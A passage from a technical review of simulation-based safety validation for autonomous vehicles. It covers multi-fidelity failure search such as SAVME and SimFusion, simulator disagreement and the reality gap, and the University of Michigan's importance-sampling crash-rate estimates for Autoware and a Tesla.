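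The MetaDrive experiment changed only the time step, from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. A search using only the fine 0.1-second step needed 44,800 steps to find a crash. With a crash from the coarse 0.5-second simulation as a guide, the search needed 19,760 fine steps, or 15,230 if it also reused the trained network. But finding the first crash took 25,600 coarse steps. If a coarse step takes as long to compute as a fine one, the totals are 45,360 and 40,830 steps, so using the coarse simulation saves at most 9 percent of the computation.

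The approach is worthwhile when a high-fidelity step takes much more computing than a low-fidelity one. In another experiment, the high-fidelity version simulated lidar readings and built a map from them. The search needed 100,000 low-fidelity steps and 6,330 high-fidelity steps, instead of 135,000 high-fidelity steps. Koren and colleagues also transferred a crash to NVIDIA's DriveSim, where 4,060 steps took 10 hours. They warn that some failures in a high-fidelity simulator may have no close counterpart in a low-fidelity one, and that starting from low-fidelity failures can make those harder to find. The car in all these tests followed a simple braking formula, so the results do not show how well crashes transfer for complete driving software.

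*SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) trained a program to choose the settings of a commercial simulator from Applied Intuition. The program varied 16 settings, including the update rate, shadows, viewing distance and the number of times a lidar pulse can bounce. During training, it ran each scenario once with full settings and once with a combination that needed less computing. A combination succeeded if both runs gave the same result on whether the car failed and the reduced run stayed within a time limit. The program counted successes for each value of each setting and increasingly chose the values that did well. It learned in the same way which scenario parameters tend to cause failures.

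After training, SAVME found failures almost 18 times as fast as random testing with full settings. Only part of this came from cheaper simulation:

| | Random tests, full settings | SAVME |
|---|---|---|
| Relative time per run | 1 | 0.25 |
| Share of runs that found a failure | 17% | 74% |

Lower-fidelity settings made each run four times as fast, and a better choice of scenarios made each run about 4.4 times as likely to find a failure. A program that learned only which scenarios to run could have achieved the second gain at full fidelity. The overall 18-fold gain also depended heavily on the time limit, which was 30 percent of the full running time. Limits of 20 and 40 percent gave gains of about 8-fold and 9-fold.

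SAVME settled on 2 updates per second, a rate at which a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves 7 metres between updates. Its full setting was 10 per second, the lowest rate in the MetaDrive experiment. Agreement with "full fidelity" therefore means only agreement with the reference setting the researchers chose. SAVME also uses the same settings for all scenarios. It judges each setting separately, although a short viewing distance may be harmless at 10 updates per second but dangerous at 2.

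*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) had already used multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization to choose both the test and the fidelity level in simple simulated control tasks. MFBO-Drive extends this method to driving scenarios and adds a requirement that some runs use the full frame rate.

The theory behind such methods usually requires results to change smoothly. Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, assume that a small change in a simulator's settings changes the safety margin by at most a proportionally small amount. This is plausible for a car that brakes slightly later at a lower update rate. The assumption fails if the later update makes the car pull out in front of another vehicle instead of waiting, because a small change in the update rate then causes a large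 change in the distance between them.

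## The SimFusion experiment on choosing a simulator for each scenario

SimFusion is a test generator that chooses between a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator for each scenario, whereas MFBO-Drive varies the update rate of a single simulator. SimFusion uses the low-fidelity simulator only when both are likely to produce the same verdict. Sorokin and colleagues presented SimFusion in November 2026, after more than 27,000 simulations that took about 480 hours of computing.

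The SimFusion experiment tested two driving systems, each with its own pair of simulators. Autoware Mini is a small Python version of Autoware that the University of Tartu runs on a Lexus. FrenetiX is a motion planner that the Technical University of Munich runs on a Volkswagen van.

| Driving system and scenario | Low-fidelity simulator | High-fidelity simulator | A test fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
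| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | True object positions, bicycle model | CARLA with lidar | The moving car comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian |
| Autoware Mini, cut-in | True object positions, bicycle model | CARLA with lidar | At current speeds, a collision is less than 0.5 seconds away |
| FrenetiX, motorway lane change | CommonRoad (2D) | BeamNG.tech (3D, detailed physics) | The car comes within 0.5 metres of another vehicle or misses its goal by more than 2 metres |

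In the lane-change scenario, a car also fails if it misses its goal without endangering anyone. For this scenario, SimFusion uses software from Kaufeld and colleagues to build the same road and traffic in both simulators. Otherwise, their results might disagree only because they had run different scenarios.

### How SimFusion runs a search

1. Run a set of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the verdicts agree. The researchers used 592 scenarios.
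2. Train a classifier on these pairs. From a scenario's parameters, it estimates the probability that the two simulators will agree.
3. Set a threshold for that probability. The researchers chose 0.8 as the best balance between recognising agreements and recognising disagreements.
4. Generate a first group of 10 to 20 scenarios, spread evenly over the parameter ranges.
5. Run each scenario in the low-fidelity simulator if its probability of agreement is above the threshold, and in the high-fidelity one otherwise.
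6. Score each scenario by how close it came to a failure, for example by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian.
7. Keep the most dangerous scenarios, combine the parameters of pairs of them and change some values slightly at random. Run the new group from step 5, and continue until the time is up.
8. Rerun failures from the low-fidelity simulator in the high-fidelity one, and count only those that occur there too.

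Suppose the classifier gives a scenario with a slow car and a distant pedestrian a 0.95 probability of agreement between the simulators. SimFusion runs this scenario in the low-fidelity simulator. If a scenario with a faster car and a closer pedestrian gets 0.6, SimFusion runs it in CARLA. The lower probability means that the low-fidelity verdict is doubtful, not that the car will probably hit the pedestrian.

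Step 7 compares scores from the two simulators directly, although the same scenario may produce a distance of 1.5 metres in one and 1.2 metres in the other. The researchers acknowledge that such differences can affect which scenarios the search keeps.

### Why agreement is easier to predict than the outcome

Sorokin and colleagues used *surrogate-assisted testing* for comparison. In this method, a surrogate model predicts a scenario's score in the high-fidelity simulator, and the program puts a margin equal to the model's average error around the prediction. If the whole range lies on one side of the pass mark, the program accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it runs the high-fidelity simulator.

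For example, if the pass mark is 1 metre and the average error is 0.8 metres, a predicted distance of 3 metres counts as a pass, because subtracting the error still leaves 2.2 metres. A predicted distance of 1.5 metres requires a simulation, because the actual distance could be 0.7 metres.

The surrogate has to predict the combined result of perception, planning, control and the movements of other road users. SimFusion's classifier has the simpler task of predicting whether the two simulators will agree on a pass or fail. If a pedestrian steps out far ahead of a slow car, the test will pass in both simulators whether the car stops 10 metres away or 20, so the classifier doesn't have to predict the distance. When it predicts agreement, the driving software still runs in the low-fidelity simulator, and that run determines the result.

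The advantage is smaller near the border between passing and failing, where agreement depends on exactly where each simulator's border lies. That may be as hard to predict as the outcome itself. The experiment compared a yes-or-no classifier that predicts agreement with a surrogate that predicts numbers, but it did not include a classifier that predicts pass or fail directly. It therefore does not show how much of the advantage comes from predicting agreement and how much from predicting a yes-or-no answer instead of a number.

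### How often the simulators agreed

The two simulators produced the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5 percent of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX. Almost all of these matching results were passes, and only 1.7 percent of all scenarios failed in both simulators. At most about a quarter of the failures in the high-fidelity simulators also occurred in the low-fidelity ones.

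A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can find failures. A program that marked every scenario as passed, without simulating anything, would agree with CARLA on all the harmless ones.

The classifiers' F1 scores alone do not show that they learned much. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. The best classifiers scored 0.87 for the pedestrian crossing, 0.86 for the cut-in and 0.75 for the lane change. If "positive" means agreement between the simulators, a program that always predicted agreement would score 0.88 when the simulators agree 78.5 percent of the time, and 0.77 when they agree 62.3 percent of the time.

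Predictions may also get worse during a search. In a small check on scenarios from the pedestrian searches, the F1 score was only 0.74. A likely reason is that the search moves towards dangerous scenarios, where the simulators disagree more often than in the training data.

### What SimFusion found

The researchers gave each method 3 hours for the pedestrian crossing, 2.5 for the cut-in and 6 for the lane change. They ran every search six times. The table shows averages per search and counts only failures that occurred in the high-fidelity simulator.

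| Scenario | Method | Tests | Confirmed failures | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Low fidelity only | 663 | 17 | 16 |
| | High fidelity only | 360 | 76 | 30 |
| | Surrogate-assisted | 310 | 164 | 35 |
| | SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 27 |
| Cut-in | Low fidelity only | 613 | 0 | 15 |
| | High fidelity only | 320 | 129 | 28 |
| | Surrogate-assisted | 825 | 88 | 14 |
| | SimFusion | 305 | 177 | 30 |
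| Lane change | Low fidelity only | 273 | 6 | 80 |
| | High fidelity only | 70 | 16 | 320 |
| | Surrogate-assisted | 267 | 37 | 81 |
| | SimFusion | 118 | 44 | 184 |

Across the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as high-fidelity simulation alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate-assisted method. It also needed 31 percent fewer high-fidelity runs during the searches than the high-fidelity-only method. The times leave out the reruns that confirmed failures afterwards.

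SimFusion found more failures mainly because each test was more likely to produce one. In the pedestrian crossing, it ran 14 percent more tests than the high-fidelity-only search, but each test was 2.8 times as likely to produce a confirmed failure. In the cut-in, it ran slightly fewer tests, even though 28 percent of them used the low-fidelity simulator. At the average run times, that mix should have taken about 25 seconds per test instead of 30. Either SimFusion lost time managing two simulators, or the scenarios it sent to CARLA took longer than usual.

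A search can also inflate its count by finding the same fault repeatedly. To check for this, the researchers pooled the failures from all methods and grouped them by features such as speed, braking and distance to other road users. The table shows the share of groups that each method found:

| Method | Pedestrian crossing | Cut-in | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fidelity only | 23% | 0% | 22% |
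| High fidelity only | 60% | 83% | 77% |
| Surrogate-assisted | 11% | 17% | 55% |
| SimFusion | 94% | 100% | 88% |

In the pedestrian crossing, the surrogate-assisted search found twice as many failures as high-fidelity simulation alone, but they belonged to far fewer groups. SimFusion found almost every group, although its failures were less evenly spread among them than the high-fidelity search's were.

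### How much the predictions contributed

To test whether the classifier mattered, the researchers replaced it with a random choice between the two simulators. SimFusion found 17 percent more failures than this version for Autoware Mini and 22 percent more for FrenetiX. The researchers conclude that the gains come from the learned predictions and not simply from having two simulators.

The paper's own figures suggest that mixing the simulators accounts for more of the improvement than SimFusion's way of choosing between them. SimFusion found 44 failures per lane-change search. If that is 22 percent more than random choice found, random choice found about 36, more than twice the 16 from high-fidelity simulation alone. By the same calculation, random choice found about 1.8 times as many failures as high-fidelity simulation in the two Autoware scenarios together.

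An idea from Sorokin and colleagues could explain this. Simulators score the same scenarios differently, so each one steers the search in a different direction. Switching between them, even at random, may keep the search from concentrating on one kind of scenario. A developer with two simulators could try random mixing first, since it requires no training data.

### The cost of the training data

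Collecting the paired runs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. In the pedestrian-crossing scenario, SimFusion took 44 seconds of search time per confirmed failure. Spreading the 7.4 hours over six searches raises this to 62 seconds. The surrogate-assisted method took 99 seconds per confirmed failure, including its own training.

SimFusion saves time in this scenario only if the classifier is used for more than one search. With a single search, the 7.4 hours would add 108 seconds per failure, for a total of 152 seconds. High-fidelity simulation alone needs 142 seconds per failure and no training.

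Software updates limit this reuse because the classifier learns where two simulators give matching results for one version of the driving software. After an update, the developer would have to repeat at least some of the paired runs to check whether the predictions still hold.

### Missed failures and the threshold

When a scenario passes in the low-fidelity simulator, SimFusion does not check it again. To estimate how many failures it misses this way, the researchers reran a sample of these scenarios in the high-fidelity simulators. The failure rate was 20 percent for the pedestrian crossing and 16 percent for the lane change.

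Each pedestrian search ran about 168 tests in the low-fidelity simulator. If nearly all of them passed, a 20 percent miss rate means roughly 34 missed failures per search, alongside the 247 found. For the lane change, the same calculation gives about 10 missed and 44 found. Engineers looking for faults to fix can accept these misses, but they can't claim from these results that the car is safe in the scenarios it passed.

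Malayjerdi, Kaljavesi and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness after running 15,000 simulations of a self-driving shuttle for *Scenario-based Validation for Autonomous Vehicles with Different Fidelity Levels*. Low-fidelity runs were faster but missed details that led to errors in more realistic ones. Improvements to the shuttle's performance at low fidelity also carried over to high fidelity only to a limited extent. A developer who both tunes and tests software in the low-fidelity simulator may therefore see progress that largely disappears in a more realistic one.

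Raising SimFusion's threshold would reduce the number of missed failures by sending more scenarios to the high-fidelity simulator. For each of these scenarios, the developer pays the difference between the two run times, but finds an additional failure only if the simulators disagree:

extra time per additional failure = (high-fidelity time − low-fidelity time) / (1 − probability of agreement)

The table applies this to scenarios right at the threshold, using the average run times. It assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate and that every disagreement is a missed failure, so the actual computing time needed to find each missed failure is probably higher.

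| Threshold | Pedestrian crossing | Lane change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 46 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 0.8 | 69 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 0.9 | 138 seconds | 40 minutes |
| 0.95 | 277 seconds | 80 minutes |

On average, SimFusion finds a failure every 44 seconds in the pedestrian crossing and every 8 minutes in the lane change. At a threshold of 0.8, each additional failure already takes longer to find than these averages. A developer who wants to find as many failures as possible in a fixed time therefore has little reason to raise the threshold. Raising it makes sense for a developer who wants to miss as few failures as possible and can accept fewer tests. With a threshold of 1, every scenario would go to the high-fidelity simulator, and the search would lose any benefit of mixing the two simulators.

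Another option is to keep the threshold and check the passing tests afterwards. Rerunning in CARLA all 168 low-fidelity tests from a pedestrian search would add about 85 minutes to the search's 3 hours. Rerunning a random sample would take less time and be enough to estimate the miss rate, but it would leave most of the missed failures undiscovered.

A developer could also run every scenario at low fidelity first, then repeat the doubtful ones at high fidelity. SimFusion chooses the simulator from the scenario's parameters alone. A low-fidelity run would add useful information, such as whether the car passed with 5 metres to spare or only just. But each repeated scenario needs both runs, which takes 54 percent longer than a high-fidelity run alone in the pedestrian crossing and 25 percent longer in the lane change. With the 13-fold difference in run time that Kaufeld and colleagues measured,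 the increase would be only 8 percent. Running at low fidelity first would still miss failures that begin with detection errors, because the low-fidelity simulators leave those errors out.

### Whether the high-fidelity verdict is true

A "confirmed" failure in these experiments is one that also occurred in CARLA or BeamNG.tech. Results might have differed in other high-fidelity simulators. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a simple scene with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian. They counted a test as unsafe if the system did not detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them.

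| Simulator in which the search found the scenarios | Unsafe scenarios | Also unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Camera images explain only part of the difference. In 106 of the 151 PreScan scenarios that were safe in Pro-SiVIC, the two simulators moved the car and the pedestrian differently, so they did not come close to colliding in Pro-SiVIC. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC but not in PreScan. The only clear pattern in both simulators was that the system failed at speeds above 72 kilometres per hour.

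One response is to trust a failure only if it occurs in several simulators. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) ran lane-keeping networks in two general-purpose simulators and multiplied the failure rates for similar roads. If a network always failed in one simulator but never in the other, the combined rate was zero. The researchers compared the combined rates with results from a third simulator, a detailed model of a real 1:16-scale car. The combined rates matched this model better than either simulator alone did in four of six cases. The correlations were moderate, between 0.42 and 0.71 across all six cases, and the reference was itself a simulator.

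Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran two simulators while searching for failures. When a search used one simulator, on average 47 percent of the failures it found also occurred in other simulators. With two, the share rose to 70 percent. To save time, the researchers also trained a classifier to predict which scenarios the simulators would disagree on. SimFusion sends those scenarios to the high-fidelity simulator, but this earlier method discards them. The predicted disagreements lay between roads that the car could drive and roads where it failed. Discarding them gives engineers fewer false alarms to investigate, but removes tests close to the border, where Li and colleagues found most failures in their study of eight autopilots. It can also remove a genuine failure that only one of the simulators is detailed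 enough to reproduce.

Two simulators can agree and both be wrong, so the remaining check is a real vehicle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small car with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks with obstacles, and repeated the tests in a simulator built to match the car and the rooms. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while software inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. The table shows failed runs in the three cases where the simulator gave a different failure rate from the real car:

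| Driving system and track | Real car | Simulator | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, obstacles in and after a turn | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, same track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed real failures in two cases and produced failures that did not occur with the real car in the third. The researchers traced the modular system's failures to perception, because the real car completed all eight runs when they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The simulated depth sensor was too clean to reproduce these failures. Mixed reality matched the real results but, like other tests with real hardware, runs no faster than real time. With so few runs and a toy-sized car, the experiment provides little evidence of how often a simulator such as CARLA is wrong about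 a full-size vehicle, but it shows that a simulator can both miss real failures and produce false ones for the same driving system.

Researchers seldom make this comparison. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce differences between simulation and reality. Many compare images, detections or paths, but only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight report how often tests passed or a person had to take over. The review concludes that more realistic images or physics do not in themselves show that simulated and real tests give the same verdict. Autoware Mini and FrenetiX both run on real vehicles, but the SimFusion experiment included no real drives, so it is unknown how many of the confirmed failures would occur on the road.

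## The Michigan experiments on testing mainly the dangerous moments

A search such as SimFusion's can find hundreds of failures without showing how often the car would fail in ordinary traffic. A research group at the University of Michigan wanted to measure that frequency, the crash rate, in far fewer simulated miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. Its method makes the simulated drivers around the car behave dangerously much more often than real drivers do, then corrects the result for the exaggeration.

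### The curse of rarity

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put the US average at 1.9 crashes per million miles. A simulator that faithfully reproduces ordinary traffic therefore spends nearly all its computing time on uneventful driving. Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain very little information about them, a problem Liu and Feng (2024) named in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

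The rarity of dangerous moments is a separate problem from the number of possible scenarios. Even with a complete list of scenarios, a developer who sampled them as often as they occur in traffic would see mostly harmless ones. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer crashes to study.

### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of a particular drive x in real traffic, and let C(x) be 1 if that drive ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The crash probability is the sum of P(x) × C(x) over all possible drives. A tester can choose different probabilities q(x), under which dangerous drives are more common, and multiply and divide by them:

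sum of P(x) × C(x) = sum of q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × C(x)

The right-hand side is the average result of drives sampled with the altered probabilities, with each crash counted as P(x)/q(x) instead of 1. This ratio is the drive's *weight*, and the technique is called *importance sampling*. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as every drive that could end in a crash can still be sampled.

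Suppose a test drive ends in a crash once in a million times. Feng and colleagues consider an estimate precise enough when its 90 percent margin of error is 30 percent of the estimate. With ordinary sampling and a crash probability of p, this takes:

number of runs = (1.645 / 0.3)² × (1 − p) / p ≈ 30 / p

That is 30 million runs. Suppose every crash begins with another driver swerving into the ego vehicle's lane. Such swerves happen in one drive in 100,000, and one in ten of them causes a crash. The tester makes the swerve happen in half of all runs, so each crash has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002.

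| | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a swerve | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Runs with a crash | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Estimated crash probability | 1 in 1 million | 0.05 × 0.00002 = 1 in 1 million |
| Runs needed | 30 million | 570 |
| Crashes expected in those runs | 30 | 29 |

Both methods need about 30 crashes, but importance sampling avoids simulating the millions of uneventful drives between them. If the other driver swerved in every run, 270 runs would be enough. However, the test would miss any crash that happens without a swerve, so the estimate would be too low.

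### Why the weights become unstable

A real drive involves many decisions by many drivers, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them:

weight of a drive = product of (true probability / altered probability) over all decisions

Eight drivers who each make ten decisions a second for one minute make 4,800 decisions in total. If the true chance of a risky choice is 1 percent and the tester doubles it to 2 percent, each risky choice multiplies the run's weight by 0.5 and each normal one multiplies it by 1.0102. A typical run contains 96 risky choices and ends up with a weight of about 7 billionths.

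The weights of all possible runs must average 1, so almost all of the total weight comes from extremely rare runs with enormous weights. A tester will probably never see one, and the estimate will be far too low. If one does occur, the estimate jumps. The average squared weight, which largely determines how many runs the tester needs, is about 40 billion in this example, compared with 1 in unaltered traffic.

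In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues avoid this by altering very few decisions. An unaltered decision has a ratio of 1, so it does not affect the weight. If the tester in the example altered 5 decisions instead of 4,800, the average squared weight would be 1.03. The researchers justify the restriction with US crash data from 2018, when crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5 percent of fatal injuries.

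At each moment, their program considers every manoeuvre open to each nearby vehicle and calculates:

criticality = probability that a human driver would do this × probability that it would cause a crash

The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and all others continue to drive normally. The tester does not know how the car under test will react, and therefore uses a stand-in driver model to estimate the crash probability. A poor stand-in makes the test less efficient, but it biases the estimate only if it rules out a manoeuvre that could lead to a crash.

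### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method used a hand-written rule to decide how often the challenger should act dangerously. Feng and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used in self-play. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not work because most moments in a drive have no influence on whether a crash follows. Those moments add noise to every update of the network but, on average, no useful signal.

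*Dense reinforcement learning* trains only on moments when some manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle could lead to a crash within about a second, and it joins these moments as if they had followed one another directly. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the ego vehicle to brake. A second car used the opening to change lanes 2.8 seconds later and caused the collision. Training skipped the 28 time steps between the two manoeuvres, so the algorithm could more easily credit the first one with part of the reward for the crash.

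In a 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng explain that the network needs to train on near misses as well as crashes, because it has to learn which dangerous situations the car under test can escape.

Feng and colleagues first trained a network simply to cause as many crashes as possible, using the eight vehicles closest to the ego vehicle. Dense learning discarded 80.5 percent of whole drives and 99.3 percent of time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, but one trained on all the data made no progress.

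To measure a crash rate, the Michigan researchers trained a different network whose only output is the probability that the challenger carries out its dangerous manoeuvre. The reward is zero for a drive without a crash and negative for a drive with one. The penalty grows with the crash's weight, because a few heavily weighted crashes make the estimate unreliable.

The network can avoid this reward's penalties by no longer producing the crashes that are hard to measure. When the network's choices determined which drives it trained on, the finished test underestimated the crash rate. The researchers therefore fixed the chance of a dangerous manoeuvre at 1 percent when collecting the training data, so the network could not change it.

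### How many runs the method saved

The table compares the number of runs needed for the 30 percent margin of error:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
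| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

The 400-metre highway test is the best check on the method, because the researchers also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic there. The weighted results matched the results of those drives in crash rate, crash types and severity, within the precision of the test.

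The track experiments used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware on two closed tracks in Michigan: a 4-kilometre highway loop and Mcity, the university's model town. In these mixed-reality tests, the tracks were otherwise empty, and a simulator sent the positions of virtual cars directly to the planning software. The experiments therefore tested the car's real steering, brakes and tyres but not its detection of other vehicles.

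The baseline of 25 million ordinary laps was calculated, not driven, and it depends on simplified traffic. With the full driver model, the researchers expected to need around 10,000 laps even with their method. That was too many for a university group, so they switched to simpler simulated drivers for the track. The often-quoted range of 1,000 to 100,000 times faster therefore combines two kinds of traffic, and the lower figure is the better guide to what a developer could expect.

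These factors also leave out the computation for training, which ran on 500 processor cores. A developer may be able to reuse the trained traffic for several versions of the driving software, since it was about 1,000 times as efficient as ordinary traffic for a second car model without retraining.

### Crash rates and collections of crashes

On the 400-metre highway, the car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 runs in the trained traffic and in 1.6 of every 10 million in ordinary traffic. Without the weights, a tester would overestimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic by a factor of 20,000. The same car would also have had a different raw crash rate if the challengers had been more aggressive.

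Failure counts from a search such as SimFusion's cannot be corrected with weights, because nobody knows how often each scenario it finds occurs on the road. The car that fails in more scenarios may even be the safer one. If one car fails in 50 scenarios that each arise once in a billion miles, and another fails in a single scenario that arises once in a million miles, the second car crashes 20 times as often.

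*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring what share of the scenario space is dangerous, regardless of how likely each scenario is. This requires no data on human driving. Engineers don't need the probabilities to fix faults, but they do need them to compare a vehicle with human drivers.

### Where the true probabilities come from

Feng and colleagues' estimate is unbiased in the sense that it agrees on average with their own model of ordinary traffic. If that model is wrong, extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error. In the swerve example, if real drivers swerve once in 10,000 drives instead of the once in 100,000 that the model assumes, the true crash probability is ten times the estimate.

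The researchers built the 2021 model from 186 million data points recorded by instrumented cars in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The data covered highway driving in daylight on dry roads and included about 14,000 lane changes. For each traffic situation, the researchers counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions: 31 levels of acceleration or braking and a lane change to either side. Counting works well for common behaviour, but it assigns zero probability to any dangerous manoeuvre that never appears in the recordings, and no weighting can correct that.

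Fitting a curve to the data fills such gaps, but the result depends on the shape of the curve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a neural network to predict a car's next acceleration and the likely spread around that prediction. They then simulated traffic with two different curves for the deviations. With a bell curve, human drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a single crash, although the real rate of about 2 per million miles would mean about 70. The other curve makes large deviations much more common:

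share of deviations larger than s = (1 + s/a)^(1/k), where k is negative

Here s is the number of predicted standard deviations. With a = 5 and k = −0.21, the researchers' average for human drivers, 3.7 percent of deviations are larger than five standard deviations, compared with 0.00006 percent for a bell curve. This is close to 4 percent, the most that any distribution can have that far from the mean if the standard deviation is correct. The network therefore probably also underestimated the spread, and a wider bell curve would have come closer.

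With the heavier-tailed curve, simulated drivers had 3.1 crashes per million miles, which Chen and colleagues describe as consistent with the real rate. Their test statistic implies that this figure is based on only about four crashes, so the true simulated rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 per million miles. The experiment provides strong evidence against their bell-curve model but does little to confirm that the heavier-tailed curve is accurate.

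Learned driver models can also produce too many crashes. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, trained a neural network on traffic at a busy Ann Arbor roundabout. The network reproduced normal driving well but crashed far too often. They added a second network that steers vehicles out of imminent collisions, but let a small share of the collisions happen anyway. They adjusted that share until crash rates and types matched local records. Chen and colleagues object that such a correction can change the model's predictions by several orders of magnitude.

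The Michigan group's latest model simulates human error. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each simulated driver has a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers run the simulation, compare the mix of crashes with real statistics, adjust the probability of each type of error, and repeat. In Part II (2026), the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records.

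That agreement mainly confirms that the tuning worked. A crash requires both a mistake by one driver and a failure by the other to avoid it, and crash records show only the combined result. If simulated drivers make half as many mistakes as real ones but fail twice as often to avoid the resulting crash, their crash rate will still be right, but a self-driving car tested among them would meet only half as many hazards as on the road. Records of near misses could reveal such an error.

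*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) instead uses data from real crashes to guide the behaviour of simulated drivers. Any such model needs updating as traffic density, vehicles and driving habits change over the years (*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, 2025).

### The 2026 tests of Autoware and a Tesla

In Part II, Liu and colleagues applied the method to a recent version of Autoware in a simulated Mcity. After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing on several cloud servers, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also showed that Autoware got stuck at one roundabout after replanning its path around a car that was edging in, a bug its developers have since fixed. At a junction, it stopped for a car facing a red light because its prediction module ignored traffic lights.

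Importance sampling is hardly necessary for a system this unsafe. At one crash every 330 miles, ordinary simulation would reach the 30 percent margin of error in about 10,000 miles, or 400 hours of driving at 25 miles per hour. The method matters most for cars about as safe as a human driver, and the Autoware result does not show how well it works for them.

The comparison with humans also depends on the benchmark. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the group's simulator, reported 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware, or about 2,000 times the human rate. The ratio has since halved because the estimate for Autoware fell and the group raised its human benchmark from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

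The choice of simulated traffic may matter even more. Ordinary testing at Mcity in 2023 would have needed 21 million laps, which implies about one crash in 700,000 laps. Mcity is a small site, so the crash rate in the 2026 study is probably at least a thousand times the 2023 rate. The 2026 study tested different software in different traffic, and the published results do not separate the two effects.

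As in 2023, the planner received the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate excludes perception failures. Liu and colleagues name this as a main source of the sim-to-real gap and suggest adding NVIDIA's sensor simulation. Measuring a crash rate of 3 per million miles in ordinary traffic takes about 10 million miles. At 25 miles per hour and OmniDreams' 2.5 GPU-hours per simulated hour, generating the images for that distance would take a million GPU-hours. A thousandfold reduction from importance sampling would bring this down to 1,000, but the group has not yet shown that the reduction holds when failures can also begin with a missed detection.

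Alongside the crash-rate estimate, the study includes a pass-or-fail test of 14 driving skills, similar to a driving licence test. For cut-ins, the researchers extracted 11,701 real examples from a public dataset and chose 36 test cases, weighted toward situations that require hard braking. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79 percent of runs. The confidence level stated for each pass depends on the assumption that a car that handles one case will probably handle similar ones. Li and colleagues' study found inconsistent autopilots, which is a reason for caution about that assumption.

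The only commercial system in the study was a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. On the Mcity track, the researchers used a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms to test two skills with five cases each. The Tesla passed all ten. Even if these had been a random sample of such situations, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers intended the track test only as a demonstration. They propose both tests for independent assessors, and write that no systematic third-party programme for testing self-driving vehicles exists yet.

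## What Waymo and Baidu simulate, and what Waymo's 2026 recalls show

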